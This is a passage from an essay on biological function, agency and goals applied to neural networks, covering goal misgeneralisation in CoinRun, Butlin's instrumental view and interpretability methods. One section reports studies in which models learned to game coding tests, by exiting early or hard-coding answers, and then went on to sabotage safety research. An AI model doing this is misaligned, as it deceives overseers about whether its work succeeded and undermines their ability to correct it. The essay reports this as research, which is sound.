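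Sober's distinction rules out by-products, but it does not settle which step in a causal chain was selected for. The frog's detector responded to something small, dark and moving, this led the tongue to the prey, and the prey fed the frog and helped it leave offspring. Each step contributed to the detector's success, so none is a by-product like the colour of the balls. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats this as a separate and more serious problem, which would remain even if many small, dark, moving things were inedible. In Neander's example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found better pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects.

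### What the signal's user needs, and what the detector responds to

Millikan starts from the system that uses the signal, which in the frog is the prey-catching system. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. On her theory, the signal therefore means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The signal did not have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to be useful.

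One problem is that a successful snap required more than food. A fly with a deadly infection would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy fly with a hungry crow nearby. The signal might then have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about", which is implausibly specific. Millikan can exclude constant conditions such as gravity, because a signal's meaning concerns only things that vary with the signal. This reply works less clearly for infections, which vary from fly to fly.

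Paul Pietroski raised another difficulty in 1992 with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and no kimu represents anything as red. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it.

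Neander argued that selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, not to their nutritional value, so on her theory the signal represents those features. Likewise, the kimu represent red. She also argued that this kind of description fits how scientists explain vision.

The drawback is that a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, although a frog with brain damage may still make one by snapping at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander also needs a rule to stop the signal from meaning "light of a certain pattern on the retina", since the system responds to that too. Her rule is that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Some critics doubt that this rule is consistent with the rest of her theory.

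Nicholas Agar combined the candidates into "small, dark, moving food". Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's signal is harmlessly indeterminate, like a vague word. For a theory of function, as opposed to meaning, it also seems reasonable to keep both Millikan's and Neander's answers. The detector has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and the prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the detector performs its function but the prey-catching system does not.

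### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a similar coincidence in training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

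The researchers tested the agent in levels where the coin was placed at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on.

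An agent that ignores coins can still touch many of them on its way. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so the difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

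Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing coins randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels, and more such levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and their agent learned to get coins anywhere. But a little variety was not enough in the maze with the mouse and the cheese, where the agent kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues made the corner region where they placed the cheese quite large.

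If the developers had given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end instead of for touching the coin, and the agent always did both or neither in training, every attempt would have earned the same reward. With the same initial weights and random numbers, each update to the weights would also have been the same, because it depends on the size of the reward and not on the developers' reason for giving it. Training would have produced the same network, so the original rewards are not enough to tell whether the policy is for getting coins or for reaching the end.

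We also know that the program gave the reward for touching the coin. By Sober's test, touching the wall at the end was a by-product, because moving the wall away from the coin would not have moved the reward. Running to the right, however, was how the agent got to the coin, so it belongs to the causal chain, like the frog's response to small, dark, moving things. On an account like Millikan's, the policy has the function of getting the coin and fails when it runs past it. On an account like Neander's, a policy that never responded to the coin cannot have acquired the function of responding to it, and by running right it does what training favoured it for.

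In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the effects only partly coincided. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use before opening the last chests. Collecting keys had contributed to the earlier rewards only as a means of opening chests.

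### The same behaviour under different instructions

Language models trained towards the same behaviour can carry over different tendencies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example. When tested without the instruction, this model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

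They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The loss −log p shows how this could work. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single adjustable score. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). If p is 0.01 without the instruction, the gradient is −0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, the gradient is −0.1, so training pushes towards Spanish only about a tenth as hard.

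In this case, the history distinguishes the two tendencies if it includes the instructions and what the model would have done before training. A model that already speaks Spanish when told to has little to learn about speaking Spanish, just as selection cannot spread a trait that every animal already has. So the low loss on the Spanish answers does not mean that training produced a general tendency to speak Spanish.

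A more serious example is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) similarly requested the unwanted behaviour in prompts during supervised fine-tuning. In four settings, models learned less of that behaviour without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach.

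Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced MacDiarmid and colleagues' effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat without a prompt excusing it had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs, while those given such a prompt scored close to models that never learned to cheat.

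Without the prompt, each rewarded answer both passed the tests and did something the developers seemed not to want. The prompt permits the cheating, so the second description no longer applies. It therefore separates two things the model could learn from training, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

However, what a model already associates with cheating also matters. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after the same reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Other documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and models trained on these made more such judgements after learning to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude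 that the documents could create a new association more easily than override an old one, though they tested only one model and one environment. Their result also shows that a model's stated attitude to a behaviour is a poor guide to how training that behaviour will affect the model.

Other results are less consistent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), an attempted open replication at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from the prompts, according to Jose and Stastny. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and changed little beyond seeking reward where it was easy to get. Where the prompts work, they may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained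 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including benign ones.

### Can new tests settle it?

New inputs can certainly distinguish between ends that coincided in training. In CoinRun, moving right and going to the wall coincided, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Their formal method for identifying an agent's goal treats such behaviour as evidence about which reward it is pursuing. For two candidates, the method gives

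P(coin | path) / P(end | path) = [P(path | coin) / P(path | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

If both goals predict the same path in every training level, the first ratio on the right is 1, and watching the agent there never changes the odds. Suppose instead that the coin is away from the usual route, and that an agent seeking coins would run past it with probability 0.05, while one seeking the end of the level would do so with probability 0.9. Each time the agent runs past the coin, the odds that it is seeking coins fall by a factor of 18. If it does so in three such levels, even odds become 1 to 5,832.

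This identifies what the policy pursues now, which is not necessarily its function. If the function were whatever the policy does on new inputs, running past the coin could never be a failure. Editing the weights after training so that the agent sought coins would also change its behaviour, but not what training had favoured.

Looking inside the network has the same limitation. The earlier experiment on a maze network showed that some of its channels guide the mouse towards cheese, but this alone does not show why training produced them. The answer may also differ from one part of a network to another. Langosco and colleagues' agent had both a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and across 950 images the presence of the coin made no significant difference to them. The policy still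 moved the agent through the wall.

A selected-effect account can still use both kinds of test as evidence about the past. Researchers could take copies of the network saved during training, turn learning off, and move the coin. If every copy ignored the coin, the rewards were strengthening a tendency to run right, whatever the developers intended. If the early copies followed the coin and later ones did not, the history would be more complicated. This applies Neander's reasoning to training, because it tests what the system was sensitive to when it received the feedback. The account is still historical, but the history now includes the mechanism that led to the rewards as well as the rewards.

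This will not settle every case. A network might respond to the combination of a coin and a wall, and react to a coin alone in a way that never affected its behaviour in training. Training would not have favoured that reaction, which would be an accident of how the network learned the combination. A similar problem arises with some bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that lead them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that a person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. We can say that the magnets failed to lead the bacteria to the mud, or that the bacteria correctly followed the magnetic field to a place that was fatal. If selection favoured following the field because it led to the mud, both descriptions are true, and there may be no further fact about which one gives the function.

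## When a trained system has goals and not only functions

A network whose parts gain functions through training may still have no goals, just as a heart has a function but pursues no goal. Butlin (2022) observes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that hearts and agents, unlike glaciers, can succeed or fail, but an agent does so as a whole system pursuing a goal. To find out what else an agent needs, he starts from a theory by Fred Dretske and sets aside definitions of agency made specifically for living things.

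### Dretske's bird

Dretske held that an action is behaviour controlled by thought, and that only learning can give thought this control. On his account, an output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

- States of type R correlate with some feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in a state of type R.
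- It learns this partly because states of type R correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever the bird sees one, and learning connects this state to pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so Dretske says the state comes to represent them. The bird then pecks because it "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it.

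Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that without this requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He admits that the requirement needs more defence. His reply will not persuade anyone who follows Nagel in counting a thermostat as goal-directed.

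Butlin himself objects that the theory is too permissive, even with the learning requirement. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by gradient descent on labelled examples. Some pattern of activity inside such a network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects the pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. It has the function of classifying images, but it does not seem to pursue anything.

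### Credit for earlier actions

AlexNet's training differs from reinforcement learning in two ways that Butlin thinks matter. AlexNet is given the right answer for each image it has just seen, and its own response doesn't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its action helps determine the situation it faces next. To do well over a whole episode, such as a complete game, it may have to take an action that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible.

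On Butlin's "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. Butlin holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense.

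His main example is Q-learning, the method behind DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. The system then raises its estimate if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative.

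Suppose a player can pick up a key, which earns no points, and then open a door, which does. The system currently values picking up the key at 2 and opening the door at 10. If γ is 0.9, the error after it picks up the key is

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

If the system corrects half of each error, the value of picking up the key rises to 5.5. Walking over to the key has had a value of 0 so far. The next time the system does it, the error is 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, so the value of walking there rises to about 2.5. Credit for the door has now passed back to two earlier actions that earned no points themselves.

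If there is also a prize worth 3 points next to the key, and taking it ends the game, the system at first prefers the prize, because 3 is more than 2. But if it tries the key once, it will prefer the key from then on. With γ at 0, the error would have been −2, so the key would have lost value and the system would have kept taking the prize.

Two other learning methods are sensitive to consequences, and Butlin counts systems that use either one as agents. R-Max learns a model of the environment and uses it to look several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete episodes, averages the total reward that followed each choice, and then favours the choices with higher averages, without recording how a choice led to the reward.

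### Butlin's verdicts

Other systems meet only part of the definition, or seem to:

- **Bandit problems.** A system chooses repeatedly among several levers that pay out at different average rates. It learns which lever pays best, but its choices never change the situation it faces, so it is not generally an agent.
- **Planners with a supplied model.** A programmer describes the environment, and the system calculates the best course of action. It may look many steps ahead, but it has learned nothing, so it is not an agent.
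- **Frozen policies.** If engineers stop training a reinforcement learner and fix its policy, it is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. An untrained one is not yet an agent and becomes one gradually.
- **Supervised imitations.** A network that copies a reinforcement learner's behaviour through distillation is not an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to instrumental value.
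- **Base language models.** A model with only next-token pretraining is not an agent. Its predictions did not affect the text it received during training, so it could not learn to produce one word for the sake of a later one.

Butlin excludes planners such as a chess program with the rules built in, because they have little independence from what their designers knew. This verdict is hard to accept. Such a program may sacrifice its queen because this leads to checkmate, which seems a clear case of doing one thing for the sake of another. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, instead takes the essential property of an agent to be the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A planner has this ability from the start, whereas a Q-learner arguably lacks it, since it stores how good each action is but not what the action leads to.

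### Two policies that behave alike

An imitation of an agent is a harder test, because it can behave exactly like the original, for example by picking up keys in just the same situations. Butlin accepts that history alone can determine which of the two is an agent, and he thinks Swampman would not immediately be one. He doubts that an account based on what happens inside a system at the moment of action could do better. He argues that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, but their outputs have very different explanations.

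AlexNet and DQN also differ in how they currently operate, since only DQN's outputs change its next inputs. The imitation and the original agent both have this feature, so only that pair isolates the effect of history. The imitation picks up keys because the original did, and the original did so because keys led to doors, so the keys' instrumental value may seem to explain the imitation's behaviour too. Butlin replies that instrumental value explains the imitation's training data, but that the imitation's own learning was not sensitive to it.

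Other kinds of copying make this reply less convincing. If engineers copy a frozen policy to a second computer, the new copy has never received a reward, but it would be odd to say it lacks the original's goals. On Millikan's theory, copies likewise inherit functions. Butlin therefore needs a reason why copying the weights preserves a goal and copying the behaviour does not. He could say that the weights preserve the internal states that reinforcement learning formed, whereas a system trained to imitate the behaviour may produce the same outputs by other means. But then the difference depends partly on how the two systems work now.

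If training resumed and the door stopped earning points, the reinforcement learner would come to value the key less, while the system trained by imitation would keep picking it up for as long as its examples showed this. Butlin cannot use this difference to separate them, because he also counts policies that no longer learn as having goals.

### Models of people who have goals

Base language models imitate on a much larger scale. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe pretraining as behaviour cloning, or learning to reproduce recorded behaviour. Much of this behaviour had a purpose. Chess records, for example, contain sacrifices that players made in order to win later. On Butlin's view, a model can learn to predict these sacrifices without learning to make them in order to win. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents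 agenty* similarly argues that such training gives a model no apparent incentive to develop external instrumental abilities that span more than one prediction.

A model might still look ahead internally, because working out a player's plan helps predict the next move. Butlin says this is not agency if it serves only to predict the next word. After training, however, the model's moves affect what it reads next. If it answers each of its opponent's replies with another move towards checkmate, it has the goal of winning under Nagel's analysis but no goal under the instrumental view. The instrumental view better explains where the skill came from, but someone playing against the model has good reason to use Nagel's description.

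Butlin later became less strict. His paper *The agency in language agents*, as summarised in the university teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, treats chatbots without fine-tuning as borderline cases. Whether they count as agents depends on whether they learn systematically enough from the text they are given, which they can do without any change to their weights. He counts the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 as agents. These were 25 characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model with stored memories and a list of goals. The model periodically drew conclusions from the memories, and those conclusions affected the character's later decisions.

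### Reinforcement learning over long episodes

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier training on people's preferences, in which the model gives one response, receives a score, and the episode ends. In the newer kind, which they call agentic reinforcement learning, training tries to raise the expected value of

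R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where each R is the reward at one step of the episode.

Whether a language model trained on single responses has goals depends on what we count as one output. If the whole response is one output, the training looks like a bandit problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) instead describes reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with each token as an action, the text so far as the state, and a reward only at the end. On this description, an early token changes the input for every later one, so the training meets Butlin's second condition. According to the slides, Butlin reaches a similar verdict on chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback, but notes that their training deals with separate prompts and not whole conversations. Treating each token as an output seems reasonable, because the model computes tokens one at a time.

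This problem largely disappears when a model uses tools. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for such training, treats each round of interaction as an observation, an action by the model and a change in the environment. For example, the model might run a program and read the error message before choosing its next action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal in ordinary language, acts by calling tools or writing code, and gets a reward only at the end of the episode, if it has completed the task.

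Suppose a coding model searches the existing files before making changes in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 60 per cent of the attempts that begin with a search and in 40 per cent of the others. If success earns a reward of 1 and training subtracts the average reward of 0.5, searching gets an average signal of +0.1 and not searching gets −0.1. Training therefore makes the model search more often because searching leads to more successes, although the search itself earns no reward. This resembles Monte Carlo control, and a model trained this way satisfies the instrumental view.

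However, reinforcement learning may explain only part of the model's behaviour. The rewards explain most of its habit of searching first if they raised the rate from 30 to 90 per cent of attempts, but little of it if pretraining had already brought the rate to 99 per cent.

The instrumental view is also more useful for deciding whether a model has a goal than for identifying that goal. Butlin describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to total reward. But in a coding task, the prompt asks for a working program, while the reward may depend on passing certain tests. Writing a working program and passing those tests can coincide throughout training, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did in CoinRun.

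Asking a model what it wants may not help establish whether it has goals. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* summarises an experiment in which language models changed the quality of their work in response to encouragement, role-play instructions and signs that a request was harmful, but not when given a chance to bring about outcomes they had reported preferring.

Butlin also distinguishes goals from desires. The slides illustrate his view with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin thinks a desire must also play a role in practical reasoning, and that a system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. Park and colleagues' characters fail the second condition because the designers fixed their goals. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea makes a related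 condition part of agency itself, arguing that agents characteristically have ways of keeping their representations coherent.

### Two animats with perfect scores

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks what a system needs to have goals of its own, and argues that evolving to succeed at a task is not enough. Her animats are simulated creatures that move left or right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. Fifty separate populations started with no connections between these elements and evolved for 60,000 generations, with selection for the number of blocks correctly caught or avoided. Thirteen produced animats with perfect scores.

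Albantakis compares two of these animats. In one, signals pass only forwards from the sensors to the motors, while in the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. The description "trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits the behaviour of both perfectly, but she points out that it is also the rule she and her colleagues used for selection, so it may reveal nothing about the animats themselves. Measuring how much information their internal states carry about the blocks does not solve the problem, because a researcher has to choose which features of the blocks to look for.

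Albantakis proposes that a system with its own goals must be integrated, meaning that each part both affects and is affected by the rest. Integrated information theory measures integration with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is zero for a network that only passes signals forwards. In one animat (a simulated creature), two connected hidden elements have a Φ above zero and so form a unit distinct from their surroundings. Albantakis does not conclude that this animat has goals, because she thinks goals would require a far more complex structure.

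The instrumental view draws no such distinction between the animats. Neither learns during its life, so both fail Butlin's formal definition. But he also says that a suitable history of selection could give rise to goals. These animats seem to have such a history, because an animat's movements change what its sensors receive next, and selection depended on its total score. If this history is enough, both animats have the same goal.

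Albantakis's condition makes sense if the question is whether a goal matters to the system itself. It is less relevant to explaining or predicting behaviour, since she accepts that a network without feedback could in principle perform any task. Six of the thirteen successful populations evolved feedback connections, so feedback gave no clear advantage in this task, though more integrated networks evolved in a harder version.

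Her condition also conflicts with Butlin's verdict on DQN. DQN passes each input forwards through its layers, so it would have a Φ of zero. Adding a loop through the environment would not change this, because Albantakis does not count the animat without internal feedback as integrated, even though its movements affect its sensors.

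## What a component of a neural network is for

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network describe its parts by what they are for, whether or not the network has goals. They might report that one part copies names and another works out which state a city is in. They usually learn this from experiments on the trained network, without asking how training produced those parts. That practice fits Robert Cummins's account, in which a part's function depends on what it does now.

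### Cummins's procedure

Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975) starts with a capacity of a whole system, breaks it into simpler capacities, and assigns these to the parts. His example is an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and they do the tasks in a certain order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is whatever we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, he may have a function in making only one of them.

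Functions are therefore relative to an explanation. On Cummins's definition, the function of x in a system s is to do φ, relative to an account A of how s is able to do ψ, if

- x is capable of doing φ in s, and
- A adequately explains s's capacity to do ψ partly by citing x's capacity to do φ.

For the heart, φ is pumping, s is the circulatory system, and ψ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes round the body.

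The definition doesn't refer to history or benefit. Cummins writes that if flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. The definition also rules out malfunction, because a part that cannot do φ does not have φ as its function. Cummins sets aside remarks that a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent any, because they refer to what designers or users intend. Brains have no designers, and he notes that in complex computers, real and intended functions may differ.

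The definition may seem to count too many effects as functions. The heart's thumping explains the rhythm of the noise that the circulatory system makes, so thumping could be a function relative to an account of that noise. Cummins answers that an analysis is more valuable if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's, if they are of a different kind, and if the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets all three criteria poorly. He accepts that the appropriateness of talking about functions is therefore a matter of degree, with no sharp line between functions and mere effects.

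### Jaws and malformed hearts

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, defended Cummins's account as a description of what anatomists do. To explain how a fish's jaw crushes things, an anatomist might cite a muscle that pulls two bones together. If there is nothing more to explain, the analysis has little value. It has much more if the muscle is far weaker than the bite and moves one bone into a supporting position at the right moment in a complicated grinding motion. The anatomist may have chosen to study the jaw because the fish eats snails with it. But learning that the fish also uses its jaw to make mating sounds would not change what the muscle does in crushing.

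Millikan and Neander objected that an account without history cannot explain why a malformed heart counts as a heart. Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists identify organs by their fine structure, their connections and their origin in the embryo. Specialised discs join the cells of mammalian heart muscle, so an anatomist with a microscope could recognise a heart that had never pumped. They also contrast "kneecap", which describes a bone roughly by what it does, with "patella", which identifies it anatomically. Anatomists can therefore classify organs without selected effects, but this does not give them a standard of malfunction by which to say that a heart that does not pump is supposed to.

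Parts of networks can also be named by location or by function. "Layer 2, Head 3" gives a location, while "induction head" describes what the part does. If damage stops it from doing that, it is still Layer 2, Head 3, but whether it has malfunctioned depends on which account of function one accepts.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

The choice between accounts of function can make an estimate of how much of the genome is functional roughly seven to ten times larger. *The Case for Junk DNA* reports that in 2012 the Encyclopaedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project claimed it could assign a "biochemical function" to 80 per cent of the human genome. ENCODE looked for activities that known genes and their regulators show, such as the copying of DNA into RNA. *On causal roles and selected effects* objects that these activities don't prove that DNA is useful. Useful genes show them,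 but useless DNA may too, because cells are noisy. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to saying that a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the hood.

The critics looked for evidence of selection instead. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so DNA that matters to survival or reproduction changes less over evolutionary time than other DNA. Using this test, Rands, Meader and colleagues (*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, 2014) estimated the share of such DNA at 8.2 per cent. Ponting (*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, 2023) describes a later comparison of 240 mammals that put the share at 11.6 per cent or more, at least 332 million of 2.85 billion bases. The same project examined 15.6 million sites where proteins that can regulate genes attach to the DNA, and 88 per cent showed no sign of conservation.

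The lower figures are also uncertain, because species gain and lose functional DNA, so a comparison of distant relatives misses some of it. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of evidence, including conservation and biochemical activity, and classed 33.3 per cent of the genome as functional.

Neither the selected-effects account of function nor Cummins's causal-role account supports ENCODE's claim that 80 per cent of the human genome is functional, though biologists often present the dispute as one between the two accounts. For Cummins, a protein's attachment to a stretch of DNA has a function only if it helps to explain some capacity of the cell or the organism, and ENCODE did not show this for most of the sites. Its standard was closer to that of Bock and von Wahlert, who counted all the properties that a feature has because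 of its form. Cummins's account does allow some unwelcome functions, however. Certain repeated DNA sequences cause Huntington's disease, and his account makes causing it their function when the aim is to explain how the disease develops.

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, conclude that all genomic structures have effects but only some have functions. The same distinction applies to a neural network, where nearly every neuron responds to something. A neuron that is active when the text mentions Paris may have no role in the network, just as a stretch of DNA may bind a protein without having a function. To assign the neuron a role, researchers have to show that its activity influences something the network does.

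### Removing and replacing activity

Researchers investigate what a component does mainly by ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they disable the component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how the network's answers change. In activation patching, they replace the component's output with the output it had on a different input.

Suppose a model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and scores "Mary" 3 points above "John". If researchers change the second "John" to "Mary", the model scores "Mary" 3 points below "John". They can then run the changed sentence again, replacing one component's output with its output from the original sentence. If the two names now score equally, the component has restored half of the six-point difference. This experiment shows that the component carries information about which name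 came twice, whereas an ablation shows only that a component matters somehow.

The components in these studies are often attention heads. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and let successive layers add to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can look at. It then copies a mixture of the values, giving position j the weight

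e^(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ)

where q·kⱼ is a score for how well the query matches the key at j. If there were only two positions, with scores of 4 and 0, the weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, it raises the probability of 0, because 0 followed A last time. It relies on a "previous token head" in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position, so that the position of 0 also records that A came before. At the final A, the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies 0 to the output. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found them in models with up to 13 billion parameters, though their strongest causal evidence came from small models. The heads formed at about the same time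 as a sudden fall in the loss during training.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John. They identified a circuit of 26 heads. Some, including induction heads, detect that "John" appears twice. Others use that information to direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of its average preference for the right name.

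Attribution graphs extended this kind of analysis to larger models. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. A graph shows which features affected which others as the model answered a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas and for capitals together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

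This is very close to Cummins's procedure. The researchers divided the capacity to answer the question into two simpler ones, finding a city's state and finding a state's capital, and assigned each to a group of features. The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the original network, so the swap in the original is better evidence. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In July 2025 they added a way to trace why an attention head attends to a particular word. But each graph still covers only one prompt, and the same feature may have a different role in another.

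All of these results establish causal roles. They show what a component contributes to a capacity the network has now, and they would still hold if someone had typed in the weights by hand.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because "backup" heads that had previously done little began to copy the name. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found a similar response in models recalling facts, where disabling one attention layer increased another layer's effect on the answer.

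Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether models compensate for ablated components outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using text like that in the training data. They found this self-repair in models of different sizes. It was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

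One reason a network can partly recover from the loss of a component is a normalising step at the end, which divides the accumulated numbers by a measure of their overall size. Suppose the components together contribute 5 points to the right answer, one attention head supplies 3 of them, and the divisor is 10, so the final score is 0.5. Without the head, the score would be 2/10 = 0.2 if the divisor stayed the same. But if the numbers are now smaller overall and the divisor falls to 8, the score is 0.25. The network has recovered a sixth of the loss without any other component taking over the head's task. Rushing and Nanda also identify a small number of neurons that contribute through what they call anti-erasure. These neurons normally cancel part of the output of earlier components, and they cancel less when that output is missing.

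McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should attribute the answer to the original layer or to the circuits that compensate when it is removed. On Cummins's account, this depends on the capacity we are explaining. In the intact network, the name movers' function is to copy the name. If we are explaining how the network gives the right name even after damage, the backup heads have a function too. A component can therefore have a role even if removing it barely changes the answer, so researchers need to measure what it contributes in the intact network as well as what happens without it.

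Self-repair is harder to explain as a selected effect. McGrath and colleagues point out that it protects models against damage that never occurs in use, so it seems to waste parameters. It appears even in models trained without randomly disabling components, a practice that would favor backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the network's current estimate of the answer. Later layers would then correct an error whether it came from a difficult sentence or from an experimenter's ablation. In Sober's terms, training would have selected *for* correcting estimates, and surviving ablation would be a by-product.

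### Following an induction head through training

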